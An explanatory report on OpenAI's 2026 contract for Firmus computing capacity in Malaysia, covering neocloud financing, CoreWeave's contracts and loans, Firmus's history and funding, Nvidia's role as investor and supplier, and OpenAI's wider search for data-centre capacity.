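# OpenAI's contract with Firmus for computing capacity in Malaysia

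## How AI companies rent computing capacity

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI and the Australian company Firmus announced that OpenAI would use dedicated computing capacity from two data centres that Firmus plans in Malaysia. Firmus (2026) called OpenAI an "anchor customer" in a partnership of several years, but did not give the contract's price, size or exact length. AI companies now commonly obtain computing capacity, or compute, through contracts like this one. Compute means the use of processors and the power, cooling and networks they need to run.

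AI companies need computing capacity both to train models and to run them for users. In training, thousands of processors work through a large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, continues for as long as people use it, because every question typed into a chatbot requires new calculation. Better software can reduce the computation each answer needs, but at any given level of efficiency twice the use takes roughly twice the processors, so a company whose products are gaining users has to keep adding capacity. OpenAI gave this as its reason for going to Malaysia. Sachin Katti, its vice president of compute strategy, said in the Firmus announcement that the new data centres would help it "serve growing demand".

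### Who owns what, and who pays whom

Renting AI processors usually involves several businesses. Nvidia designs most of the chips, known as graphics processing units (GPUs), and other manufacturers produce them and assemble them into servers. A landlord owns the data centre building, and a power company supplies the electricity. A company called a neocloud buys the processors and rents them out, mostly to a few large customers. The AI company runs its own models on the neocloud's machines and retains ownership of its data.

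Neoclouds differ somewhat in whether they own or lease their data centres. Firmus installs its machines in halls that it either owns or leases, as Sean (2026) explained in *What Does Firmus Do?* for the investor site Second Order. CoreWeave, the largest of the American neoclouds, leases nearly all its data centres but has begun to develop its own.

CoreWeave is listed on Nasdaq and has to publish its accounts, which are the best available example of where a neocloud's money goes. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* shows revenue of US$5.1 billion for the year, 67% of it from Microsoft. For each dollar of revenue, the expense of running the data centres, chiefly rent and electricity, came to about 28 cents. Technology and infrastructure came to another 57 cents, most of it depreciation, since CoreWeave writes off its servers over six years. Interest on its debts came to 24 cents. Together these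 three expenses exceeded revenue, and CoreWeave lost US$1.2 billion. Neoclouds rely heavily on borrowing, and the interest rate they pay matters about as much to their survival as the rent.

### A contract from reservation to payment

Most contracts between neoclouds and AI companies are secret. One exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the companies' chief executives signed in May 2025. CoreWeave filed it with the US securities regulator after blacking out sums and many of the time limits. The two companies had agreed to keep even the contract's existence confidential, except from the lenders whose money CoreWeave needed to perform it.

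OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave is a framework, and each purchase under it requires a separate order form. The form reserves a stated amount and type of equipment for OpenAI's exclusive use. CoreWeave keeps ownership of the equipment and may replace parts with equivalents, but it needs OpenAI's written consent to change the technical specification. In September 2025, OpenAI placed an order under the agreement and committed to pay up to about US$6.5 billion by the end of May 2031.

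That commitment is normally take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave reported that its committed contracts generally have initial terms of one to six years and that customers often pay part of the price in advance. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity in New Jersey for five years from Nebius, another neocloud, for up to US$17.4 billion regardless of use. It committed nearly US$7 billion of this upfront, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026).

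Once a customer has signed an order, the neocloud seeks loans to buy the equipment. CoreWeave usually sets up a subsidiary, transfers the customer's contract and the machines to it, and has it borrow against both. A loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha shows CoreWeave assigning part of a March 2025 contract with OpenAI to a borrowing subsidiary this way. The lenders release the money in stages as CoreWeave buys the equipment, an arrangement known as a delayed draw term loan. The loans cover only part of the purchase price, so the neocloud has to raise the rest from customers' advances, share sales or other debt.

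The neocloud then has to buy the chips. CoreWeave generally orders only what its signed customers require, through individual purchase orders, and has no long-term contract that guarantees supply. It can't easily switch suppliers, because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia GPUs. If the supplier requires payment before delivery, the neocloud needs cash well before its customer owes the regular fees. Sean identified this as the main obstacle for Firmus, which has to pay for chips before the customers who have signed for them start paying.

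CoreWeave's data centre leases have initial terms of five to fifteen years, while its customer contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. If customers leave when their contracts expire, CoreWeave will still owe rent on any leases that run longer. By the end of 2025, it had also signed leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres, with estimated future payments of US$38.5 billion.

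A site is ready for service when the customer can begin to use it. Depending on the contract, the customer's term starts on a fixed date or when the neocloud delivers the capacity. The customer then pays regularly, usually every month, but a neocloud that has borrowed against the contract cannot spend the money freely. Under CoreWeave's loans, customers' payments go into restricted accounts and cover operating expenses and administrative fees first, then scheduled interest and repayments. CoreWeave receives what is left, monthly or quarterly, only if it has met its financial covenants and is not in default. Bankers call this order of payment a waterfall, and the neocloud's shareholders come last in it.

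### When the customer can stop paying

Take-or-pay protects a neocloud when a customer needs less capacity than it ordered, but not when the neocloud itself fails to deliver. Under the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and CoreWeave, OpenAI owes nothing for services that CoreWeave does not perform because of an outage, a government order or another event outside its control. If such an event lasts thirty consecutive days, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and reclaim the part of its advance that CoreWeave has not yet earned.

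The public text of the agreement has no separate clause on late delivery, and the delivery dates belong in the order forms. The text does include a general right to terminate for a material breach, after written notice and a period in which the party at fault can fix the problem. That period is longer if the party has already started on a remedy and is making its best efforts. A missed date would therefore probably lead to negotiation before cancellation, though a customer's order form could set stricter terms.

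A delay may not be the neocloud's fault. In November 2025 CoreWeave announced that an outside developer was late with several data centres. A neocloud in that position has ordered machines but has no building to install them in, and its customer has to wait.

The agreement also covers non-payment by the customer. OpenAI must notify CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees at any point in the next four months. If CoreWeave terminates for non-payment, it must keep the service running through a transition period, on certain conditions. It may then sell the machines or rent them to another customer, and must deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI owes. These terms entitle CoreWeave to recover the full amount, but a default by one of the largest buyers of compute would most likely come when used AI servers were hard to sell, and OpenAI would probably struggle to pay the difference.

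### Why an anchor customer makes borrowing cheaper

An anchor customer is a large customer whose early commitment helps a developer raise money for a site. If a data centre has no customers, repayment of its loans depends on the future rental price of chips that lose value every year. Once a strong company has signed a take-or-pay contract, the lender mainly worries about whether that company will stay solvent and whether the neocloud will deliver. When Nebius announced its contract with Microsoft, it said it expected to borrow against the contract on terms "enhanced by the credit quality of the counterparty".

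CoreWeave's loans give some idea of how much this is worth. In July and September 2025 it arranged loans at 4.00 and 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for overnight lending in US dollars. In March 2026 it raised US$8.5 billion at 2.25 points above SOFR, or a fixed rate of about 5.9%, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*. That loan was secured by computing equipment and a customer contract, and CoreWeave announced that Moody's had rated it A3, which is investment grade. The customer was Meta, with contracts worth at least US$19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Two months later CoreWeave borrowed again, at 4.50 points above SOFR.

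The Meta loan thus cost about two percentage points less than the loans before and after it, so a general fall in CoreWeave's borrowing costs cannot explain the gap. The rate was lower even though the loan was non-recourse, meaning that the lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but cannot pursue CoreWeave itself. If the US$8.5 billion loan is fully drawn, a difference of 2.25 points saves about US$190 million a year. The loans differ in other respects, so Meta's involvement may not account for all of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that the discount depends on the anchor customer's credit, and that a customer with weaker finances than Meta's would bring a smaller one.

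A varied group of customers or a guarantee from the chip maker can also reassure a lender. In August 2026 CoreWeave closed a US$2.6 billion loan supported by contracts with a range of customers. The contracts averaged three years and the loan runs for about five, so the lenders accepted that CoreWeave would have to find new contracts for the machines before the debt was repaid. Verdict reported a US$6.3 billion agreement under which Nvidia guarantees to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell.

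### What a megawatt figure measures

Companies usually state the size of these deals in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, rather than in numbers of processors. One reason is that chips change quickly, and a data centre may house several generations over its life. A processor count is also of little use unless the reader knows the model. A data centre's electrical supply changes far less and limits how many machines can run at once. Power is also often the hardest thing to get, and CoreWeave listed failure to secure enough of it first among its business risks.

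Capacity figures in megawatts are not always comparable, because some companies count only the power that reaches the computers, while others count the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. A site that draws 100 MW might feed 80 MW to its machines, and either number could appear in a press release.

The stage the megawatts have reached matters more. Operating capacity is built, switched on and usable by customers. Planned capacity may be anything from a half-finished hall to a piece of land with an application for a grid connection. Contracted capacity, as Firmus uses the term, is capacity that customers have signed for, whether or not anyone has built it. "Contracted" can also describe power that a computing provider has secured for its own future use. CoreWeave used the word this way when it reported about 3,100 MW of "contracted power" at the end of 2025, when it had just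 over 850 MW active.

On the day of the OpenAI announcement, Firmus said its contracted capacity was more than 900 MW. Two of its seven sites were operating, and it aimed to have the other five ready for service within 24 months. Sean put its operating capacity in November 2026 at about 46 MW, roughly a twentieth of the contracted figure. Growth on this scale is possible, as CoreWeave went from 70 MW at the end of 2023 to 360 MW at the end of 2024 and more than 850 MW at the end of 2025. But CoreWeave started from a larger base and raised about US$18 billion in debt and equity in 2025 alone.

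CoreWeave reported a backlog of US$66.8 billion at the end of 2025, thirteen times its revenue for the year. The company said the backlog would become revenue only if it delivered the capacity and kept it available.

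## Firmus from its founding in 2019 to August 2026

Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019 to mine Bitcoin, according to Startup Daily's *AI data centre startup Firmus valuation trebles to $6 billion*. Curtis put in A$250,000 at the start, and he and Rosenfield now run the company as co-chief executives. In 2016, a court sentenced Curtis to two years in prison, with release after one, for an insider-trading conspiracy that had made A$1.43 million, according to *Insider trader sentenced to full time imprisonment*, a notice from Australia's federal prosecutor, the CDPP.

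### Bitcoin mining, cheap power and cooling

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete at a repetitive calculation, and the winner of each round receives new coins. A coin is worth the same wherever it is mined, so a miner's profit depends heavily on the price of electricity and on how much of it goes into cooling. The work is also rarely urgent. *A Crypto Grid?*, by the Australian law firm Hamilton Locke, pointed out that this lets miners run flexibly and use cheap power that has no other buyer.

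Firmus set up in Tasmania, an island state with plenty of hydropower. Rosenfield said in *Launceston's role in launching computing juggernaut* (Treacy, 2022) that the company chose the state for its green energy and cheap electricity. By 2022 Firmus employed 25 people there and had a 24,000-square-metre research site at St Leonards, on the edge of Launceston. Rosenfield said the company had built the facility about four years earlier, which would be around 2018, slightly before the usual founding date of 2019.

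At St Leonards, Firmus worked on immersion cooling. Most data centres blow chilled air over their servers, but air carries heat poorly. Firmus stood its servers upright in tanks of fluid that does not conduct electricity. Pumps pushed cool fluid in at the bottom, it rose past the hot components, and a heat exchanger cooled it before it returned. Firmus' *Carbon-aware Computing* (2021) says that one tank could hold 100 kilowatts of servers, compared with 20 to 25 kilowatts for an air-cooled rack.

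Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power entering a data centre divided by the power that reaches its computers. The world average in a 2020 survey was 1.59, so every 100 kilowatts of computing needed another 59 for cooling and other systems. Firmus claimed 1.03. If both figures are right, its tanks cut total consumption by about 35% compared with the average data centre, or by about a fifth compared with the PUE of 1.3 that Firmus gave for the best air-cooled sites. In 2022 Rosenfield put the saving at about 50%. Servers in tanks need no fans, which saves some power that PUE leaves out, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

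The founders soon saw other uses for the tanks. *Firmus redefines cloud sustainability with ultra-efficient data centre* (Canonical, 2022) describes how Firmus moved from mining to a public cloud called Supercloud, which customers began testing in early 2022. Canonical supplied the cloud's software, so its account is partly an advertisement, but it shows why Firmus was well placed for AI. GPUs produce a lot of heat in a small space, and Firmus had already built equipment to remove it.

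Supercloud, Firmus's Tasmanian cloud, was supposed to start with 20 MW of computers and reach 40 MW within six months. But in November 2026 Sean counted only two operating Firmus sites, in Melbourne and Singapore. Either Supercloud never grew to that size or Firmus had shut it down by then.

### Singapore

Curtis moved to Singapore in 2023, and Firmus was incorporated there when it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus targets $2bn ASX IPO* (2026). Sean's figures imply that the company's Singapore data centre has a capacity of only about 4 MW, since Melbourne accounts for 42 of the 46 MW in operation. But Asia brought in nearly all of Firmus's revenue before the Melbourne site opened. In the year to June 2026, Firmus had revenue of US$50.8 million, of which only US$1,327 came from Australia, and lost US$68.2 million.

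In June 2025 Firmus signed a memorandum of understanding with the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore to study whether seawater could cool AI data centres. According to the authority's *MPA and Firmus Technologies to Study Seawater Cooling for Sustainable AI Infrastructure* (2025), the two planned to research and test modular units that could stand along the waterfront. The authority would advise on where to put the water intakes, how to manage the discharge and how to keep shipping safe. Their joint statement gave no site, budget or deadline, and the study still had to determine what environmental analysis such a project would need.

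### Project Southgate

That same month, Firmus returned to Launceston with a much larger plan. Tasmania's premier, Jeremy Rockliff, joined Curtis and Rosenfield to announce a zone for AI data centres in the north of the state. The zone centred on Project Southgate, a campus at St Leonards that Firmus (2025) said would provide up to 400 MW. The first stage was to deliver 90 MW by 2026, beginning with 44 MW, according to w.media's *Transformational Industry Coming To Northern Tasmania* (2025).

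Launceston's council approved the five-hectare site in July, with conditions on noise, stormwater and landscaping. w.media's *Firmus raises further AUD 500m for expand AI factories nationally* (2025) described a plan for 36,000 Nvidia GPUs in two stages, with 300 MW in the second. It also repeated a company claim that the new design used up to 60% less energy than a traditional data centre. Firmus stated a PUE of 1.10 for that design, slightly worse than the figure for its old tanks, so better cooling can account for only about half of the claimed saving.

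In October 2025 Southgate became a national programme. Firmus (2025) announced an alliance with Nvidia and CDC Data Centres, an Australian company that builds and runs data centres, to reach 1.6 gigawatts (1,600 MW) of capacity by 2028. CDC would provide the buildings, and Firmus would fill them with Nvidia's machines. The new sites would be in Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney and Perth. Firmus estimated that the full programme would cost A$73.3 billion and that the first stage, in Melbourne, would cost A$4.5 billion.

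Much less than 1.6 gigawatts had been committed at that point. Infratil, a New Zealand-listed company that owns part of CDC, had to tell its shareholders what the deal involved. Its *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* (2025) described a first stage of about 40 MW at one Melbourne site, or 2.5% of the 1.6 gigawatts. CDC would "look to" house the rest as Firmus grew.

Firmus also fell behind schedule. It had expected its first 54,000 GB300 processors, Nvidia's top model at the time, to arrive in Tasmania and Melbourne by the middle of 2026. The Melbourne processors were due to start running in April, but Epoch AI's *Southgate Melbourne* (2026), an independent estimate based on satellite images and company statements, put the opening in August. In May, Epoch AI had counted 53 cooling units on the roof, up from 30 the previous October, but thought construction was unfinished. By March,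 Firmus was saying it would complete the Tasmanian campus in late 2026.

In March 2026 Firmus signed a three-year contract with Aurora Energy, Tasmania's publicly owned retailer, to supply electricity for Launceston. Supply was due to start in August 2026 and rise to a maximum of 104 MW from November (Aurora Energy, 2026). Firmus also promised that Southgate would lead to up to 5.1 gigawatts of new renewable generation across Australia, so that it would not just use existing supply. A three-year contract does little by itself to fulfil that promise, because lenders to a new wind farm usually want a buyer for ten years or more.

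Power became a larger issue in June 2026, when plans emerged for two more Tasmanian sites, at Bell Bay and Wesley Vale. ABC News (2026) reported that all three sites together would make Firmus the state's biggest electricity user. Firmus told the state that the three sites would create at least 590 direct construction jobs and 170 permanent ones, according to a paper from the Parliament of Tasmania (2026).

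Firmus was still negotiating Bell Bay's electricity supply when it published answers to residents' questions. It offered to cut the site's consumption whenever the grid ran short of power, much as a Bitcoin miner would. An AI company that has reserved Firmus's machines around the clock may be less willing to have them switched off. Batteries could help during brief shortages. At Launceston, Firmus plans to feed power from its backup batteries into the grid when demand peaks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

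### The Melbourne contract

On 2 March 2026 Firmus announced a contract for about 18,400 GB300 processors in Melbourne. Firmus (2026) gave its value only as a "multi-billion dollar commitment" and described the customer as a leading global technology company. The customer was Meta. Macdonald (2026), a columnist at the *Australian Financial Review*, had written three weeks before the announcement that Firmus was close to signing Meta, and Sean later identified Meta as the customer in the Melbourne hall. Firmus and Meta signed another contract in September 2026.

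The Melbourne contract changed the purpose of the site. In October 2025, Firmus said that 18,500 processors there would serve Australian businesses, universities, government and start-ups, with only surplus capacity going to allied countries. It presented the project as a way for Australia to control its own AI infrastructure. Five months later, it had rented nearly all of those processors to one American company. Smaller Australian customers would have to wait for new machines in Melbourne or for another site.

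An anchor customer of Meta's size made sense for Firmus because the company had just arranged a very large loan that it could draw only against contracts of this kind.

### Share sales and the debt facility

Firmus funded its expansion through a rapid series of share sales and one debt facility. Its valuation rose from A$1.9 billion in late 2025 to US$5.5 billion in April 2026. That was a more than fourfold rise at the February 2026 exchange rate, when US$10 billion was worth A$14.2 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Firmus lands $14b debt facility led by Blackstone, Coatue*. Reports often confuse the two currencies. The Next Web, for instance, treated both valuations as being in the same currency and described the rise as nearly threefold.

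The reported total has a similar problem. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) reported in April that Firmus had raised US$1.35 billion in six months. The share sales announced since September add up to about US$1.16 billion at February's exchange rate, and a currency mix-up would explain the difference. In August, Firmus (2026) said it had raised more than US$3 billion in the past year, which is consistent with the individual rounds.

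| Date | Amount | Valuation after the sale | Main backers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A$330 million in shares | A$1.85 billion | Ellerston Capital, Nvidia | Startup Daily, w.media |
| November 2025 | A$500 million in shares | About A$6 billion | Sold through the broker Morgans | w.media |
| February 2026 | A$100 million in shares | | Maas Group | Capital Brief |
| February 2026 | US$10 billion debt facility | | Blackstone, Coatue | Capital Brief |
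| April 2026 | US$505 million in shares | US$5.5 billion | Coatue, Nvidia | Bloomberg |
| August 2026 | US$2 billion in shares | Above US$10.5 billion | Coatue, Nvidia, Blackstone, Jane Street | Firmus |

Firmus's valuation rose fastest between September and November 2025, when it roughly tripled. During that period, Firmus announced the alliance with CDC and Nvidia. No part of Southgate was operating yet, so investors were valuing the company on its plans and partners.

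Excluding the US$2 billion from the August round, investors valued Firmus at about US$8.5 billion, roughly 55% more than in April. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn*, compared April's US$5.5 billion with the August valuation, which includes the new money. By then Firmus had received commitments for the full US$2 billion, which does not mean it had the cash.

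The US$10 billion facility was by far the largest sum. Blackstone, an American investment firm, led it with support from Coatue, a technology investor that later led the April share sale. Firmus (2026) called it one of the largest private debt financings in Australian history. The Next Web saw it as evidence that Firmus was unusually well funded for its age.

Firmus can draw on its US$10 billion debt facility only against signed long-term contracts with large technology companies and other highly creditworthy customers, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it. The amount it can borrow, up to that limit, therefore depends on the contracts it signs. The facility is secured, so the lenders have a claim on assets if Firmus defaults. Milbank also said the money was for computing equipment in Melbourne, with further deployments expected elsewhere in Australia. Reuters' *Australian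 AI infrastructure developer Firmus lands $10 billion debt package* (2026) also described it as funding for the Australian programme. A project in another country would probably need the lenders' agreement or a separate loan.

### Batam

In June 2026 Firmus announced its first large project outside Australia, on Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore. The campus is to have 360 MW and up to 170,000 Nvidia processors of several generations, installed through 2027 and 2028. Firmus is developing the site with DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre developer. Quartz (2026) reported that the first part was due to go live in the first quarter of 2027.

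BTW Media's *Firmus, Nvidia plan 360MW AI hub in Batam* placed the campus at Kabil, an industrial park where DayOne already had a power contract. That contract is for about 450 MW, which the local utility will supply in phases over 2026 and 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Batam powers ahead as Southeast Asia's emerging hyperscale data center hub* (2026). If all of that power is available to Firmus, a 360 MW campus is feasible. Because the power will arrive in phases, an opening in early 2027 could cover only part of the campus.

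Batam is meant for younger AI companies, which Firmus and Nvidia call "AI natives". These companies may need thousands of processors but lack the credit rating to get financing. Under an arrangement that runs to 2034, Firmus buys the processors from Nvidia and sells their use as a cloud service. Nvidia provides what Firmus called "credit support". In return, it receives a share of the cloud revenue from the capacity it supports, in addition to the price of the chips.

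Firmus did not publish the terms of the credit support. In such arrangements, the supporter usually promises to cover some of the payments if a customer defaults, or to take over the capacity. Nvidia has promised CoreWeave that it will take over capacity. Either promise would let lenders judge the project partly by Nvidia's finances instead of those of a young AI company.

Firmus said it expected customers' commitments to bring in between US$25 billion and US$30 billion over the first six years, but it did not name the customers. The lower figure averages more than US$4 billion a year, about eighty times the company's revenue in the year to June 2026. The income depends on Firmus building the campus on time and on the customers remaining able to pay.

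### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia bought shares in Firmus in September 2025, April 2026 and August 2026, and it designs the processors for every large site Firmus plans. Under the October 2025 plan, Nvidia would also be a customer, renting capacity in Melbourne for its DGX Cloud service. An executive at Morgans, the broker that sold the November shares, cited "Nvidia as a customer" as a reason for investors' confidence. For Batam, Nvidia also took on some of the credit risk of Firmus's customers.

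Critics of such arrangements call the money circular. Nvidia invests in a neocloud, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. The sale raises Nvidia's revenue, while its investment helps attract other shareholders and lenders, whose money buys more chips. Demand looks strong in the sales figures, though some of it exists only because Nvidia helped pay. In a downturn, Nvidia's shares in Firmus would lose value and new orders would stop, and Nvidia might have to pay out on its credit support at the same time.

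The sums involved limit this explanation. If Nvidia had bought every share Firmus sold between September 2025 and August 2026, it would have put in a little over US$3 billion. Firmus has committed to buy US$8.3 billion of chips for Batam alone, according to Sean. Most of the money for Firmus's chips therefore has to come from lenders and customers. But lenders rarely finance a whole purchase, so share capital and guarantees from Nvidia can bring in loans several times their size.

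Rosenfield replied that the arrangement corrects an unfairness in credit markets. He told Reuters, as quoted in w.media's *Firmus & DayOne to co-develop 360MW Nvidia AI factory in Batam* (2026), that Firmus wanted to "close the gap" between large companies, which get cheap finance because of their credit ratings, and newer ones. On this view, the demand is real and only the financing is missing. Manufacturers of aircraft and farm machinery have long helped their customers borrow for similar reasons. The revenue share also gives Nvidia some incentive to see the machines used, since its additional income depends on cloud sales. By then, however, Nvidia will have collected the price of the chips, which is likely to be the larger sum.

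The objection is weak in Melbourne because Meta earns its money from advertising and can pay for the processors without Nvidia's help. The objection is much stronger in Batam, where Nvidia provides credit support because lenders would not otherwise finance the customers on the same terms. That support will cost Nvidia little if the customers find enough paying users. Otherwise, Firmus will have to find new customers for a 360 MW campus, and Nvidia will already have counted the chips as sales.

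Other backers also have overlapping interests. Coatue owns shares in Firmus, supported its debt facility and has invested in DayOne, Firmus's partner in Batam. Blackstone became a shareholder six months after leading the loan. Maas Group, which invested A$100 million, manufactures components for Firmus's data centres. Each had its own reasons to want Firmus to keep building, so their repeated investments are weaker evidence of its prospects than the same sums from outsiders would be.

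## OpenAI's search for capacity up to September 2026

OpenAI came to Firmus after almost two years of signing up new suppliers. It had previously relied on Microsoft, which invested US$1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI could therefore grow only as fast as Microsoft supplied it with machines. In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly that a lack of processing power had delayed the company's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*.

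In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new business first. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI committed to buy another US$250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The companies did not disclose when OpenAI would spend the money, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

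### From Stargate to many suppliers

The first alternative to Microsoft was Stargate, a partnership that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend US$500 billion over four years on 20 data centres. SoftBank would arrange the financing, Oracle would supply hardware and software, and OpenAI would use the computing capacity.

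SoftBank and OpenAI had planned to invest US$100 billion in Stargate immediately, but within six months of its launch they were arguing over how many data centres to build on land linked to SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops power and data-centre sites. By July their goal for the year was one small data centre in Ohio, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Trump-Led' SoftBank and OpenAI Stargate Project Falters Just Six Months After Launch*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Meanwhile, Altman was signing contracts with other companies.

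OpenAI missed its target of securing 10 gigawatts (GW) through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025. According to The Decoder, a German technology site, this is why OpenAI turned to Amazon, Google and the chip makers AMD and Cerebras. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Stargate had become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans.

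Oracle remained one of the largest suppliers. It signed a five-year contract in September 2025, according to Blackridge Research, a market-research firm. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* describes the first large project outside the United States, a campus in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati technology company. SB Energy also remained a supplier. In January 2026 OpenAI leased a data centre that SB Energy would build and operate in Milam County, Texas, and invested US$500 million in SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank invested the same amount.

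In the Texas arrangement, OpenAI does not own the land or the building it leases, but it decides which processors to install and how to connect them, according to Tom's Hardware. In Malaysia, OpenAI rents machines from Firmus, a neocloud, which has to buy the chips.

OpenAI's commitments grew much larger in the summer of 2026. In July it was planning a US$30 billion campus in Georgia and making promises to residents in the hope of avoiding local opposition (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes a campus in Pike County, Ohio, with up to roughly 8 GW of computing capacity. This is probably the same campus, with the 10 GW figure including cooling and other overheads.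 Nvidia agreed to back the first phase with as much as US$105 billion.

| Date | Supplier or site | Size | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | G42 and partners, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW | | IEEE ComSoc |
| July 2025 | Oracle, United States | 4.5 GW, later 6 GW | Five years | *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, 鲍 and 张, Blackridge Research |
| September 2025 | CoreWeave | One order of up to US$6.5 billion | To May 2031 | CoreWeave |
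| October 2025 | Microsoft | US$250 billion | | 鲍 and 张 |
| January 2026 | SB Energy, Texas | 1.2 GW | | OpenAI |
| Early 2026 | Amazon | 2 GW, within a contract of US$138 billion | Eight years | 鲍 and 张 |
| July 2026 | Campus in Georgia | 3.2 GW, US$30 billion | | Collins |
| August 2026 | SB Energy, Ohio | Up to about 8 GW | | Bloomberg |

The table excludes the plan OpenAI and Nvidia announced in September 2025 to deploy 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to US$100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were deployed. The plan was a letter of intent, and The Decoder later reported that it would not go ahead in its original form. It also concerned whose chips OpenAI would use, so adding it to the data-centre contracts would count some capacity twice.

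Two months after the Firmus announcement, TensorWave, an American company that rents out AMD's processors, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Among OpenAI's contracts with smaller neoclouds, this is the closest comparison to the Firmus deal.

### How much of the capacity exists

In April 2026 OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its target of securing 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg specified that the 10 GW was capacity under signed contracts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had added 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. Jim Carroll reported in Converge Digest that OpenAI's next target was 30 GW by 2030.

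OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disclosed in January 2026 that the company's capacity in use had grown from 200 MW in 2023 to about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI had under contract in the United States four months later. Much of the rest will take years. Most of Oracle's 6 GW was still in development in September 2026, and only the first 800 MW of the Ohio campus is due by 2028.

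OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of its capacity serves users and how much trains models. Friar said that the company commits money in stages as demand appears, and its annualised revenue grew about tenfold over the period in which its capacity grew. Paying users therefore probably account for a good part of the growth in capacity, though the pattern would be the same if OpenAI were expanding its research at the same pace.

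OpenAI has also paused or dropped projects after announcing them. In April 2026 it paused Stargate UK until "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). It gave up a site in Norway. It also declined to expand at Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, where Oracle had been ready to build for another customer, according to Gardizy's *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion*.

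These withdrawals did not mean that OpenAI had enough capacity. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about US$600 billion on compute, and a July presentation raised the figure to US$856 billion. Other reports put the new total at US$750 billion by 2030. On 9 September, the day after Firmus announced its contract, the New York Times cited an unnamed person who said OpenAI was still very short of compute.

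### South Korea and the rest of Asia

Before Malaysia, OpenAI's best-known plan in Asia was in South Korea. In October 2025 Altman met the South Korean president in Seoul and signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK, two of the country's largest business groups. A presidential aide described two data centres of 20 MW each, one with Samsung in Pohang and one with SK in South Jeolla, according to Asia News Network's *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea*. OpenAI said it would share details of the scope "as plans progress".

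In February 2026 South Korea's science minister told parliament that construction of OpenAI's data centers in the country would begin in March. Reuters' *Minister: OpenAI set to start building data centers in S. Korea in March* (2026) reported that SK Telecom said the same day that it was still in talks. By September Korean media were describing the project as paused.

Unnamed sources said the project paused because the companies could not find a site with enough power and water, according to ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), a Russian summary of reports by Datacenter Dynamics and Korean media. SK said there had been no progress since it signed. OpenAI said only that the project was under discussion.

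Kim Kyung-hoon, who runs OpenAI's Korean office, gave the other explanation on the record at a press conference on 9 September. He said that "the data center we envisioned last October now differs from what is currently needed" and that coordination was therefore taking longer than expected (Shin, 2026, *Enterprise ChatGPT Use Surges 28-Fold in a Year*). He did not mention power or water, and he did not call the project paused.

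Both explanations could be true. A 20 MW data centre is a sixtieth the size of the one OpenAI leased in Texas, and a country with South Korea's heavy industry should be able to supply one. Finding a site becomes harder if OpenAI now wants something much bigger, but large sites are possible there. SK Telecom and Amazon are building a data centre in the industrial city of Ulsan that is due to start operating in the second half of 2027, and SK's chairman said in September that its planned expansion was nearing 900 MW (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*).

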